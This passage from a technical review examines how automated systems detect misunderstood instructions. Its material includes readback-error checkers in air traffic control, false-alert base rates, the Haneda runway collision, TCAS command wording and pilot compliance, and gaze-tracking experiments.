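An assistant would know its own message, which is equivalent to recognising the sender's side perfectly. By the same formula, the checker would then find 85% of errors, but 54% of its alerts would still be false. Most of the difficulty is in recognising the speech of pilots, who shorten their replies and speak over noisier channels. The combined rate of wrong recognition would have to fall below about 0.2% to meet the 10% target.

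*Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, 2022) tested the finished checker on 7.7 hours of speech from Icelandic en route control. The recordings contained 6,720 transmissions in about 2,200 exchanges, 87 of which contained a readback error. To find out which step caused the checker's mistakes, the team also ran it on material that people had transcribed or interpreted.

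| Input to the checker | Errors found, out of 87 | False alerts | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning annotated by people | 84 | 19 | 18% |
| Words transcribed by people | 82 | 113 | 58% |
| Automatic speech recognition | 72 | 163 | 69% |
| The same, with a learned model as a second check | 71 | 145 | 67% |

The full system found 82% of the errors, well above the target, but two of every three alerts were false, or about 19 false alerts per hour of speech. Extracting the meaning hurt performance more than recognising the words did, since false alerts rose from 19 to 113 even with perfect transcripts. The software had trouble with some conditions. When one controller told a pilot to cross the point RAPAX at 08:38 or later, it failed to extract the restriction. Until the team added a rule for the phrase, it also missed "on conversion", which tells a pilot to delay a change of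 speed, perhaps by 20 minutes.

The team trained the learned model in the last row, a neural network, on 103,200 artificial examples because real errors were too rare. It detected 98.1% of errors in other artificial examples, but 43% in the real recordings when used alone. This gap is a strong reason to doubt any detection rate measured only on artificial errors.

Helmke and colleagues also had six Icelandic controllers act out 76 exchanges, 51 of which contained errors. The system again found 82% of the errors, and only 13% of its alerts were false. This share was lower than in the real recordings because two-thirds of the acted exchanges contained an error. The system raised a false alert on 6 of the 25 correct readbacks, or 24%, compared with about 7% of the error-free exchanges in the real recordings, although some of those contained no readback to check.

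Even a correct alert may not be worth a controller's attention. Helmke and colleagues counted errors "according to the book", but a pilot who reads back a slightly wrong speed may do no harm, while one who turns right instead of left needs correcting immediately. They left open which errors a working system should show the controller, and which of those the controller should raise with the pilot.

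### SCOPE: a language model as the checker

HAAWAII's best checker relied on handwritten rules, and each unfamiliar phrase could require a new one. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, released in May, that uses a language model instead. It reads transcripts prepared by trained controllers, so the test excludes speech recognition errors.

SCOPE sorts each pair of transmissions into five classes: correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard, and unknown. "Unknown" covers pairs that are not an instruction and its readback, such as a question and its answer. The RIVER reply would be incomplete. The system reaches its decision in three steps:

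1. A small classifier proposes a class. It estimates a separate probability for each of the four kinds of readback, and measures how far the pair lies from the examples it learned from. If the distance to the eighth-nearest example is above a set threshold, the classifier labels the pair unknown instead of forcing it into a familiar class. This is what makes it "open-set".
2. A search retrieves up to four examples of each class. It first looks for similar controller instructions, then chooses pilot replies that resemble the new one but differ from each other.
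3. The language model, Qwen3-14B, works out the purpose and the critical details of both transmissions. It compares them before it accepts or changes the proposed class.

In one test case, a controller assigned heading 330 and the pilot read back "30". The small classifier classified the reply as correct, probably because the two transmissions were so similar, but the language model detected the missing digit. Across all incorrect readbacks, the language model raised accuracy from 72% to 91%.

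Across all five classes, SCOPE labelled 91.05% of 1,140 test pairs correctly, compared with 87.02% for the small classifier alone. The controllers' instructions and the correct readbacks came from real Chinese radio traffic, but Deng and colleagues made the faulty readbacks from correct ones by changing a value, deleting a part or rewording them. HAAWAII's learned model did far worse on real errors than on artificial ones, so SCOPE's accuracy on live traffic could be much lower than 91%.

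SCOPE also produced a proper correction for 488 of 505 faulty readbacks (96.63%). Once it has detected a fault, it only has to move the callsign to the end of the controller's instruction and present the result as what the pilot should have said. For the RIVER reply, it would repeat the whole instruction without stressing the part the pilot left out. No pilot heard these corrections, so the 96.63% measures how often the text was right, not whether it repaired a misunderstanding.

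Speed also matters, because a late alert may arrive after the aircraft has begun to move. With a smaller language model, SCOPE took 3.17 seconds per pair and its accuracy fell to 88.07%. Deng and colleagues compare that time with the average of 4.7 seconds an aircraft takes to respond to an instruction, which leaves a controller little time to notice the alert and speak.

### Checking directly from sound

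*Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (Chung, 2026) tested a model that turns audio directly into a transcript with the speakers labelled. Further prompts then make it mark the callsign, command and value. On recordings of Czech-accented radio traffic, it got 16.70% of words wrong and correctly identified the speaker as pilot or controller 96.60% of the time.

The later steps were weaker. Chung trained and tested the extraction on a one-hour annotated portion of ATCO2, a large public collection of controller-pilot recordings. The model extracted every callsign, command and value correctly in 21 of 56 test samples. Its F1 score was 0.955 for callsigns but only about 0.67 for commands and values. Chung blames much of this on inconsistent annotations. In one sample, the model lost credit for marking "one four knots" where the annotator had marked "at one four knots". Such inconsistencies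 would make the model's true performance better than its score, but by an unknown amount.

Chung demonstrates the system on two exchanges. It accepts a shortened but correct readback of a radio frequency, and it detects that a pilot has read back flight level 130 instead of 110. These examples show that the method can work, but they do not give a detection rate. For comparison, Chung cites a 2024 test by Pilmannová, Kalanin and Schmidt in which people judged 95.6% of readbacks correctly and an automated system judged 59.9% correctly.

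As Chung describes it, the system has no separate field for a condition. In the RIVER exchange, it would find "descend" and "240" in both the instruction and the reply, so it would probably accept the reply.

### Weighing errors by their consequences

An ordinary accuracy score treats a wrong altitude much like a wrong name for the next controller. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) propose scores that reflect how dangerous each error is. They asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misinterpret each kind of information, and turned the ratings into weights. A callsign or altitude has a weight of 1, a condition 0.5 and a radio frequency 0.4.

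The first score uses these weights in a simple average. Let wᵢ be the weight of part i of an instruction, and let mᵢ be 1 if the model extracted that part correctly and 0 if it did not:

AR-Lin = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weakness of an average is that several minor successes can make up for a dangerous failure. Chang and colleagues therefore prefer a geometric version:

AR-Geo = exp( Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

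Here ε is 0.00001, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A correct part adds almost nothing to the sum, while a missed one adds its weight times about −11.5, so one serious failure pulls the score towards zero. In the paper's example, a model turns "descend flight level 240" into "descend flight level 250". The linear score is 0.68, which looks tolerable, but the geometric score is 0.02. By the same formulas, a model that extracted the callsign and level from the RIVER message but lost the condition would get a linear score of 0.8 and a geometric score of 0.1.

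Controllers' ratings of 200 model outputs correlated more strongly with AR-Geo (0.68) than with AR-Lin (0.59) or an ordinary F1 score (0.44). The exact scores should not be taken too literally, because they depend on ε. If ε were 0.001, the altitude error would score about 0.11 instead of 0.02. Chang and colleagues report that varying ε over four orders of magnitude changed neither the scores nor the models' rankings. The rankings may well be stable, but the claim about the scores is hard to reconcile with the formula.

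One test of extraction used 500 real transmissions, just over half of which contained a condition. Four models with only basic instructions extracted an average of 19% of the conditions exactly. With worked examples in the prompt, the average rose to 59%. Scoring required the exact span of words, so some of the remaining failures were only differences in where the model started or ended the condition.

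A second test concerned readbacks. Chang and colleagues made 1,000 cases, 100 for each of ten types, and assigned each type a level of danger:

| Level | Types of readback |
|---|---|
| Correct | Exact; with filler words; with numbers in another format |
| High | Wrong speed or frequency; speed or frequency left out; condition left out |
| Critical | Wrong critical value such as altitude; critical value left out; wrong callsign |
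| Extreme | Two or more critical parts wrong |

The RIVER reply belongs in the "high" row, one level below a wrong altitude, but it could be as dangerous if there is traffic just below the aircraft. A fixed level for each type of error cannot account for nearby traffic, but an assistant with access to traffic data could.

Six models given no examples or special training correctly judged whether a readback was right or wrong in 71% to 79% of cases. Since 700 of the 1,000 readbacks contained errors, a program that called every readback wrong would have scored 70%. After Chang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,853 similar cases, those models scored 93% to 95%. Readbacks with a missing condition were still harder to judge than those with a wrong value or callsign.

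The models also differed greatly in how often they rated an error as less dangerous than it was. GPT-4o mini did so in 45.9% of all cases with only basic instructions, while Qwen-Plus did so in 2.3% with detailed rules and examples. These figures understate the problem because they include correct readbacks, which cannot be underrated. Of the 700 actual errors, the two models underrated about 66% and 3%. A low rate does not by itself show good judgement, since a model that rated every readback as extreme would never underrate anything. Llama 3.1 8B, without extra training, underrated only 3.1% of the cases but assigned the right level to just 24%. None of the models in the readback test was among the strongest available in 2026, so stronger models may do better.

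### How many alerts for each real error

A controller needs to know how many alerts will be false, which depends on both the checker and how rare errors are. Suppose pilots make errors in 1% of 10,000 readbacks, and a checker finds 90 of the 100 errors. These rates are illustrative but close to the measured ones.

| Correct readbacks wrongly flagged | False alerts | Alerts per real error found |
|---|---|---|
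| 10% | 990 | 12 |
| 5% | 495 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 99 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.1 |

To meet HAAWAII's target of at most 10% false alerts, the checker could wrongly flag only about one correct readback in a thousand. A less accurate checker may still be worth having, depending on the harms weighed in setting the intervention threshold, those of missed errors and of needless interruptions. Helmke and colleagues preferred no alert in doubtful cases.

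A balanced test set makes a checker's alerts look more reliable than they would be in live traffic. If half of the readbacks in a test contain errors, a checker that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the correct readbacks will be right in 95% of its alerts. In traffic where 1% of readbacks contain errors, the same checker will be right in only 15% of its alerts. Correct readbacks made up 48% of SCOPE's test set and 30% of Chang's. Chang and colleagues warn that their cases are for diagnosing weaknesses and cannot show how a system would perform in live traffic.

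A designer who knew the error rate in live traffic could convert the results, but would also need a precise figure for how often the checker flags correct readbacks, which small test sets can't provide. Even if a checker flagged none of the 300 correct readbacks in Chang's test, its true false-alert rate could be as high as about 1%, which would mean one false alert for each real error in the table above. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a checker would have to process about 3,000 correct readbacks without a false alert. At the pace of traffic on Cardosi's tapes, that is roughly 40 hours of recordings.

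The benefit also depends on who else is checking the readback. On Cardosi's figures, en route controllers would catch 89 of the 100 errors themselves. If the checker found 90% of the other 11, it would catch about ten more, but it would also raise 99 false alerts even with a false-alert rate of 1%. In approach control, where controllers miss about half of the errors, it would catch about 45 more with the same number of false alerts. An assistant that gives its own instructions may have nobody else checking the reply, in which case all 90 errors the checker caught would otherwise go unnoticed. A false-alert rate that would be unacceptable to an en route controller might therefore be reasonable for the RIVER assistant, provided that its reminders are short.

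## Accidents and cockpit warnings in service

On 2 January 2024, the crew of a Japan Coast Guard Dash 8, a small turboprop, correctly read back a controller's instruction at Haneda. They then taxied past the point the controller had sent them to and stopped on a runway where a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 was about to land. The collision killed five of the six people on the Dash 8, while all 379 on the airliner escaped. The crew had misunderstood a human controller, and although a machine detected the danger, nobody acted on its warning.

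### What the crew took "number one" to mean

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) reconstructs the exchange from radio and cockpit recordings. The controller said, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5." The co-pilot of the aircraft, registered JA722A, replied, "To holding point C5, JA722A. Number one, thank you." A holding point is where an aircraft waits before a runway, so the crew had permission to taxi up to the runway but not onto it.

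The controller used "number one" to mean that the Dash 8 would be the first to take off. Japanese controllers number departures and arrivals separately, so the first departure may still have to wait for a landing, as it did here. Their handbook had a set phrase for telling an arriving crew its place in the landing order, but none for the take-off order.

The captain believed he had permission to enter the runway. He later remembered hearing "line up and wait", the phrase that gives this permission, and then a clearance to take off. The recordings contain neither. He plausibly thought the controllers were sending him ahead of other aircraft because he was carrying earthquake relief supplies, but the controller did so to fit a slow aircraft between two landings. Just before the Coast Guard crew called the tower, the controller had cleared the A350 to land, and the crew probably did not know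 this.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:45:14 | The controller gives the instruction |
| 17:45:18 | The co-pilot reads it back |
| 17:45:25 | The captain calls for the "before takeoff" checklist |
| 17:45:41 | The co-pilot switches the anti-collision lights to white, an item on that checklist |
| 17:46:13 | The Dash 8 passes the holding point |
| 17:46:20 | A warning appears on the controllers' displays |
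| 17:47:12 | A radar controller asks the tower about the A350 |
| 17:47:27 | The aircraft collide |

The controller checked the readback, found no error and saw the Dash 8 turn towards C5. A crew that had understood would have said and done the same, so the controller could not have detected the misunderstanding from either. The photocopier's sensor had the same weakness. Deng and colleagues cite Haneda as a reason to develop automatic readback checking, although the crew's readback would have passed such a check.

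The first usable sign of the misunderstanding came when the captain called for the checklist that Coast Guard crews run after they receive permission to enter the runway. He did this 48 seconds before the aircraft passed the holding point, and the tower couldn't hear him. A cockpit assistant with a record of the instruction could have detected the mismatch and said "hold short of the runway". The evidence would not have been conclusive, because the short route to C5 left less time to prepare, so a crew that had understood the instruction might also have started the checklist early. But with an airliner about to land, a needless reminder would have done little harm.

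Less than six minutes earlier, another controller had told the same crew to "hold short of Runway 34L". The co-pilot repeated the instruction, and the two pilots then confirmed it with each other. That instruction states the restriction, which "taxi to holding point C5" only implies. Nobody can know whether the more explicit wording would have prevented the collision, but it would have made the crew repeat the restriction itself.

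### A warning that nobody used

Haneda's runway monitoring system tracks aircraft on the ground and in the air, and warns controllers when two are about to occupy the same runway. Seven seconds after the Dash 8 passed the holding point, the system turned the runway yellow on the controllers' screens and changed the colour of the two aircraft's labels. The warning lasted 68 seconds but made no sound. The controller in charge, who was watching several aircraft and dealing with a request from another unit, did not notice it.

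The controllers had also learned to expect little from these warnings. The system allows for errors in measuring position, so it sometimes gave warnings when the runway was clear. It also gave them during safe, routine operations. The controller in charge found the system hard to rely on, and the tower coordinator told investigators that even a visible warning would not normally have led to action. The tower had no rules for responding to the warnings and no formal training on them.

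The controllers never took in the warning, so this was a failure to attend to the signal, the lowest of Clark's levels, rather than a misunderstanding. Earlier false alarms probably contributed. An audible alarm might have helped, and the military-run tower at Chitose airport has had a three-stage one on a similar system since 2013. But controllers could also have learned to ignore an alarm that often sounded at the wrong time.

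About 15 seconds before the collision, a radar controller in another unit came close to starting a repair of the misunderstanding. The Dash 8 appeared to be on the runway on the radar controller's screen, so the controller expected the A350 to abandon its landing and asked the tower what was happening with the A350. The tower controller saw nothing wrong with the A350 and kept watching it. A question about the Dash 8 would have directed the tower controller's attention to the right aircraft.

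Investigators have not yet determined how much each factor contributed. The Board published a second interim report in December 2025, which Jiji Press' *Safety Board Conducts Simulation Experiment of Haneda Collision* (2025) describes. The inquiry is still ongoing, according to a 2026 paper that Japan submitted to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. The possible factors in the first report include the words "number one", the crew's hurry to leave, and a radio call from their base as they entered the runway.

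### How TCAS commands a pilot

The machine at Haneda warned controllers about a misunderstanding between people, but pilots sometimes misunderstand the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) itself. TCAS uses transponder signals from other aircraft to estimate whether any will come too close. If so, it gives the pilots a spoken command such as "Climb, climb", called a resolution advisory, and the cockpit instruments show the required vertical speed. Pilots must obey at once, even if an air traffic controller has told them something else (Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation, *Resolution advisories*, 2025).

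TCAS follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning, but it is relevant here because it compares the movement it commanded with the movement that follows, and can then change its command. Its designers assume that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds and then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g. TCAS reassesses the situation every second. If the other aircraft's movement is making the original command ineffective, TCAS can strengthen or reverse it. It can weaken the command once the aircraft are far enough apart.

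### From "adjust vertical speed" to "level off"

Version 7.0 of TCAS II came into use in Europe in 2000. Its command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but the wording left out the direction and size of the change. The pilot had to read both from the instruments, which could show a limit of 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute.

Some pilots responded to a command to reduce their vertical speed by increasing it. A bulletin from IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, reports as many as 23 such responses a year. A pilot who made this error while climbing towards an aircraft just above would approach it faster. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing from the organisation that coordinates European air traffic management, calls these responses unintentional. It also lists cases in which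 aircraft went through their assigned level after the command.

Here operators misunderstood a correct message from a machine. A table in AeroSafety World (2011) shows that an earlier version said "Reduce climb, reduce climb" or "Reduce descent, reduce descent". Version 7.0 replaced both with a single phrase that gave no direction, and used the same phrase when it weakened an earlier command. A pilot who heard it knew that something had to change but had to get the most important detail, the direction, from a different channel.

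According to AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009), the command made up nearly two-thirds of all resolution advisories in European airspace, mostly when aircraft were about to level off 1,000 feet apart. European specialists had reminded pilots what the command meant, but training alone did not solve the problem.

Version 7.1 announces "Level off, level off" instead. The new words name the manoeuvre, which is always the same. The ACAS II Bulletin's *"Level off, level off" RA* (2014) tells pilots to bring the vertical speed promptly to zero and hold it there until TCAS announces "Clear of conflict" or gives another command. Pilots no longer have to find one of four limits on the instruments, so the change simplified the task as well as the wording. Either simplification could explain any drop in errors.

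The RIVER message, "Descend flight level 240 after passing RIVER", has a similar weakness because it opens with a manoeuvre that the pilot must not start yet. "Stay at this level until RIVER, then descend flight level 240" puts the immediate action first.

### Changing the command when the aircraft don't follow it

When two aircraft with TCAS are on a collision course, their systems coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. This works only if neither crew does the opposite. On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told the crew of a Russian Tupolev airliner to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb, while the TCAS on a DHL cargo aircraft told its crew to descend. The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. The accident killed 71 people, according to Fortune (2015).

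The Tupolev crew received two incompatible instructions and followed the controller's. Rewording "Climb, climb" would not have helped much, because nothing suggests they misunderstood it. A timely reversal, telling the DHL crew to climb while the Tupolev kept descending, might have helped.

Version 7.0 could reverse a command but sometimes failed to when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height. The SKYbrary safety site's page *TCAS II version 7.1* explains that this could happen if one aircraft had no TCAS and its crew followed a controller's instructions, or if one crew ignored a TCAS command. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, calls such an encounter a "vertical chase". Version 7.1 improves the reversal logic and monitors whether the aircraft is complying with the command.

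When a crew doesn't follow a command, TCAS can respond without determining why. Reversing the command can help whether the crew misunderstood it, disagreed with it or obeyed a controller instead, because the new command is adapted to what the aircraft are doing. This is useful when there is no time to ask the crew, but it works only when another safe manoeuvre exists and the system has authority to command it. The RIVER assistant, for example, could not cancel a controller's restriction just because the pilot had started down early.

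A reversal also requires a new response from a crew that may have obeyed the first command. The method behind SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* assumes that pilots respond to a changed command after 2.5 seconds, half the delay assumed for the first command, and manoeuvre harder if the change is a reversal.

ACAS X, a family of systems designed to succeed TCAS II, gives much the same kind of spoken commands but chooses them differently. Engineers calculate a table in advance. For each combination of relative height, vertical speeds, time to closest approach and current command, the table gives the expected penalty for each command the system could issue next, and for issuing none. A collision carries a very high penalty, while unnecessary alerts and reversals carry lower ones. In flight, the system estimates the current situation and picks the option with the lowest expected penalty.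 The calculation treats the pilot's response as uncertain, so it doesn't depend on every pilot reacting after exactly five seconds. Like TCAS, the system can allow for a pilot not responding, but it doesn't work out why.

### How often pilots follow the commands

Aircraft transmit their resolution advisories to radar stations on the ground, so researchers can count responses without relying on pilots' reports. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They analysed 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and assumed that all the aircraft had TCAS version 7.1.

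Their first method compares each aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with fixed limits. By this measure, pilots followed only 38% of the commands they could assess, and 34% of the aircraft were moving in the opposite direction. However, even a pilot who reacts exactly as the designers assume can fail this test. If a level aircraft must descend at 1,500 feet per minute, the expected response takes:

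5 seconds to react + 3.1 seconds to accelerate = 8.1 seconds

The problem is greater for "Level off", because the aircraft is often climbing or descending fast when the command comes. If it is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute and the pilot responds as expected, it will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds. The first method can count this correct response as an opposite one.

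The second method allows for the reaction time and the limit on acceleration. Adding up the results for all the aircraft gives a very different picture:

| Command | Method | Followed | Weak or no response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb or descend (270) | Fixed limits | 24% | 61% | 12% | 3% |
| Climb or descend (270) | Allowing for reaction | 31% | 62% | 3% | 3% |
| Level off (759) | Fixed limits | 43% | 11% | 42% | 5% |
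| Level off (759) | Allowing for reaction | 63% | 32% | 0.1% | 5% |

The 0.1% is one case in 759. Nearly all the other apparent reversals were late, slow or still in progress. Crews now very rarely seem to mistake the command for its opposite, which is encouraging for the new wording. The 0.1% does not measure the improvement, because the earlier figure of 23 a year counts incidents, with no matching number of commands.

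Late reaction doesn't explain the poor results for climb and descend commands. Even when a climb command lasted 16 seconds or more, giving pilots ample time to respond, they achieved the required rate in only 14% of cases by the first method and responded too weakly in 48%. These figures come from only 42 commands.

Changed commands are a particular concern. By the first method, pilots responded weakly or in the opposite direction to 18 of the 29 commands that TCAS strengthened or reversed. An earlier EUROCONTROL study, which Fortune reported in 2015, covered more than 800 flights and found that pilots failed to take the correct action after about 25% of warnings and after 36% of follow-up warnings.

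An assistant that watches for misunderstandings should check whether the vertical speed is changing in the commanded direction, as well as which way the aircraft is moving. If it checks only the direction of movement, it will "correct" many pilots who are already complying. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to update its safety dashboard for airlines in 2025 to include the method that allows for reaction time.

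### Why pilots do not follow them

Radar data can show that a crew did not climb, but not why, and Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the reasons. EUROCONTROL and IATA had asked pilots about them in a survey covering the five years to 2017. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a leaflet on the results, reports answers from 3,800 pilots in 95 countries. The main reason, given for 45% of the advisories that crews did not follow, was that the crew had seen the other aircraft. The leaflet also reports that crews did the opposite of what they were instructed to do in 6% of advisories.

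A pilot who sees the other aircraft and decides that no manoeuvre is needed disagrees with the collision-avoidance command. Such disagreement is a reason to test displays that show pilots why an alert was issued. The pilot may also be looking at the wrong aircraft, and so misidentify the threat even though the command was clear.

Seeing the other aircraft cannot fully explain why pilots ignored commands. Aircraft approach more slowly at low altitude and are easier to see there, so if this were the whole explanation, pilots would ignore more commands there. But by the first method, they followed 16% of climb commands between about 3,000 and 10,000 feet and 14% above 29,000 feet.

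In SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, about 15% of pilots who had received an advisory had been involved in at least one that the crew did not follow. The leaflet instead gives the 15% as the share of advisories that crews did not follow. The analysis behind the survey put that share at about 11%, close to the 10% in the radar data where pilots did not respond or did the opposite, after allowing for reaction time. The agreement may be partly luck, since the survey relied on memory and covered different flights.

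The cases so far involve four different causes:

| Cause | Example | Evidence that would help identify it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | A pilot speeds up after "Adjust vertical speed" | A prompt control movement in the wrong direction | Name the manoeuvre |
| Disagreement | A pilot sees the traffic and carries on | Talk in the cockpit about the traffic | Show or explain the threat |
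| Conflicting instructions | The Tupolev crew obey the controller | The radio recording | Settle which instruction has priority |
| Late reaction | A pilot is still climbing eight seconds after "Level off" | Vertical speed already falling | Wait, or give a short prompt |

A pilot who responds promptly but in the wrong direction could also be following a controller's instruction, so an assistant would need the radio exchange as well as the flight data to tell why the pilot responded that way.

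### What the records leave out

Accident reports rarely record how often people received the same message and understood it. In ten days of 2022, 593 aircraft took off from the C5 entrance at Haneda, more than a quarter of the departures from that runway. Crews clearly manage such departures almost every time, but nobody has counted how many controllers said "number one", or how many crews misread it without harm. Airways, a trade magazine, reports 33 runway incursions in Japan over 15 years but doesn't give the number of instructions. The radar study is stronger on this point because its 1,256 first advisories come from over nine million flight hours, about one per 7,000 hours.

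Reports also miss misunderstandings that people caught in time. If the Coast Guard captain had seen the A350's lights and stopped at the holding point, there might have been no report. Accidents therefore overrepresent misunderstandings that gave little warning. Trends in reports can mislead too. The Swiss regulator received more reports of resolution advisories from 2022 onward, but an increase like this could come from more traffic, more conflicts or pilots reporting a larger share of them.

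Radar misses very few of the advisories that aircraft transmit, but it updates only every four seconds and a pilot has five seconds to react, so researchers using it can't always tell a prompt response from a late one. They also have no record of what the pilots said to each other.

What a crew believed at the time is the hardest thing to establish. The co-pilot at Haneda died, and the captain remembers two clearances that no recording contains. His memory seems to explain his belief, but even if it is sincere, the belief may have produced the memory. His call for the checklist is better evidence because he made it seven seconds after the readback, before there was an accident to account for.

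## Experiments on detecting misunderstanding from actions, gaze and body signals

Experiments make it easier to find out what a listener believed, because the researcher knows what the message meant and can record everything the listener does next. The experiments closest to the RIVER case used a computer game called GIVE (Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments). Research teams entered programs that guided people through a treasure hunt in a virtual building. The player had to press coloured buttons on the walls in the right order, and a wrong press could lose the game. The program continuously received the player's position and field of view and could send written instructions at any time, but the player could not answer in words.

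Many of the programs detected a misunderstanding only when the player pressed the wrong button. Engonopoulos, Villalba and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting the resolution of referring expressions from user behavior*, tried to detect it a few seconds earlier.

### Combining the wording with the player's movements

Their model makes two estimates of which button the player has in mind. The first comes from the instruction and the scene: whether the wording mentions a button's colour or position, and how prominent the button is on the screen. This estimate also allows for confusions, since someone told to press "the button next to the red button" may press the red one. The second estimate comes from the player's recent movements, such as how close each button is and whether the player is turning towards it. If a is a button, r the wording, s the scene and σ the movements, the model combines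 the two like this:

P(a | r, s, σ) ∝ P(a | r, s) × P(a | σ)

The sign ∝ means that the products must then be scaled so that the probabilities for all the buttons add up to one. The formula assumes that the wording affects the player's movements only through the button the player has in mind. In this example, with illustrative numbers, the program meant the blue button next to the red one:

| Button | From the wording | From the movements | Product | Combined |
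|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (intended) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 35% |
| Red | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Green | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 3% |

The model signals a misunderstanding when another button is over 10 percentage points more probable than the intended one, as the red button is here.

Engonopoulos and colleagues trained the model on one set of games and tested it on another with different buildings, players and programs. They compared its predictions with the buttons that players pressed in 2,094 episodes that lasted at least three seconds. Accuracy rose as the press approached, and the combined model was more accurate than either half alone. The paper plots accuracy at three, two, one and zero seconds before the press but does not state the values.

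The hardest cases were the 125 episodes in which players pressed the wrong button. The combined model identified that button in 47 of them (37.6%), and each half alone in 39 (31.2%), so even the combined model usually failed to identify what the player had taken the instruction to mean. It can still be useful when it fails at this, because a program that detects only that the player is not heading for the intended button can tell the player so. On this easier detection task, the combined model again did best, mainly because it missed fewer misunderstandings. Its lead was largest early on, when a correction would help most.

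This test used recordings, so nobody received a correction. It also counts every wrong press as a misunderstanding, although some players may have slipped or pressed a button out of curiosity. The model chooses from a complete list of buttons. A RIVER assistant would need a similar list of interpretations, such as "descend now", "descend at RIVER" and "descend at the next point", and could not detect an interpretation its designers had left out.

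### Where people look before they act

Listeners tend to look at the object they think a speaker means, often well before they reach for it. Koller, Garoufi and colleagues, in *Enhancing Referential Success by Tracking Hearer Gaze*, used this in the same virtual world, with spoken instructions. Each of their 31 participants played three games, one with each of three systems. The systems described the buttons in the same way but differed in how they monitored the player:

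- The first did not monitor the player at all, though it gave a new instruction on request.
- The second tracked movement. It waited until only one button was on the screen, and once the player had moved close enough to it, said "yes, that one" or "no, not that one".
- The third tracked the player's eyes and said the same words once the player had looked at a button for 300 milliseconds.

| | No monitoring | Movement | Gaze |
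|---|---|---|---|
| First press correct, all scenes | 86.6% | 89.8% | 93.4% |
| First press correct, hard scenes | 80.6% | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| Correct without asking for help | 83.5% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Requests for help per game | 2.26 | 1.77 | 1.14 |

Players were always right in easy scenes, where colour alone identified the button, so the whole benefit came from hard scenes. The gaze system did significantly better than no monitoring in every row of the table. Its lead over the movement system was significant only for requests for help, so the experiment does not show that gaze prevents more wrong presses than movement does.

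The movement system often couldn't tell which button the player was going to press. It gave feedback in 78% of the hard scenes, against 97% for the gaze system, because several buttons often stayed in view until the player pressed one. In one game, the player was already next to the wrong blue button by the time it was the only one on the screen, so the system said "No, not that one!" too late for the player to react.

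In *Using listener gaze to augment speech generation in a virtual 3D environment*, Staudte, Koller and colleagues measured the delay in the same experiment. When the first feedback was a "no", it came on average 4.0 seconds into the scene with gaze and 5.2 seconds with movement. Players then pressed the right button in 84% of the gaze scenes and 68% of the movement scenes.

The time players spent looking at each button also differed greatly between correct and wrong presses. Without monitoring, players who pressed the correct button had looked at it for 1.5 seconds on average and at the others for 0.2 seconds. Those who pressed a wrong button had looked at the correct one for 0.6 seconds and at the others for 1.9 seconds.

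But people also look at things they don't intend to choose. A player who is still searching may look at a wrong button for 300 milliseconds and hear "no, not that one" without having misunderstood anything. The success rates do not separate these false alarms from real detections. A needless "no" does little harm in a treasure hunt and may even speed up the search, but a pilot scanning the instruments would soon find such corrections intolerable.

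The results also make the eye tracker look more reliable than it was, because the 93.4% success rate covers only games in which the tracking worked. Koller and colleagues excluded nine games in which the tracker had registered a look at any button in fewer than 80% of the scenes. They applied this rule only to games with the gaze system, and each participant played one of these, so they excluded almost three in ten of those games.

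### Adding gaze to movement, and moving to real objects

A system can use both signals. Koleva, Villalba and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Listener Gaze on Predicting Reference Resolution*, added gaze to the movement half of the earlier model and tested both versions on 761 episodes from the eye-tracking experiment. Adding gaze raised average accuracy in predicting the player's next press from 79.3% to 83.7%. Gaze helped when more than three objects were visible and made little difference otherwise. It was also more useful several seconds before the press than just before it. Gaze alone predicted less well than even the simplest measure of what was on the screen.

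These percentages don't measure how often a model detects misunderstanding. Players in that experiment pressed the right button about nine times in ten, so a model can predict most presses correctly and still miss many of the wrong ones.

Gaze at real objects is harder to track than gaze at virtual ones, because the system must work out where the person's head is as well as where the eyes point. Mitev, Renner and colleagues (2018), in *Towards efficient human–machine collaboration*, had people wear eye-tracking glasses at a table and pick out Lego Duplo pieces on spoken instructions. Printed markers on the tablecloth let the glasses' camera locate the head. The system responded after a look of 200 milliseconds. In the first experiment, with 48 people, 8.7% of grasps were wrong, which shows that such a system can work outside a virtual world. The error rate was this low in all conditions,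 so it does not measure what the gaze tracking achieved.

In a second experiment, with 24 people, the system gave deliberately incomplete instructions, such as "Pick the big red building block" when several pieces fitted. On average, people's gaze then triggered about two negative responses for each piece, even though they had understood the words and were working through the candidates. Human helpers seem to have a similar difficulty with gaze. In a doctoral thesis, Mitev found that speakers who could see where their listener was looking gave more negative feedback, but performance did not improve.

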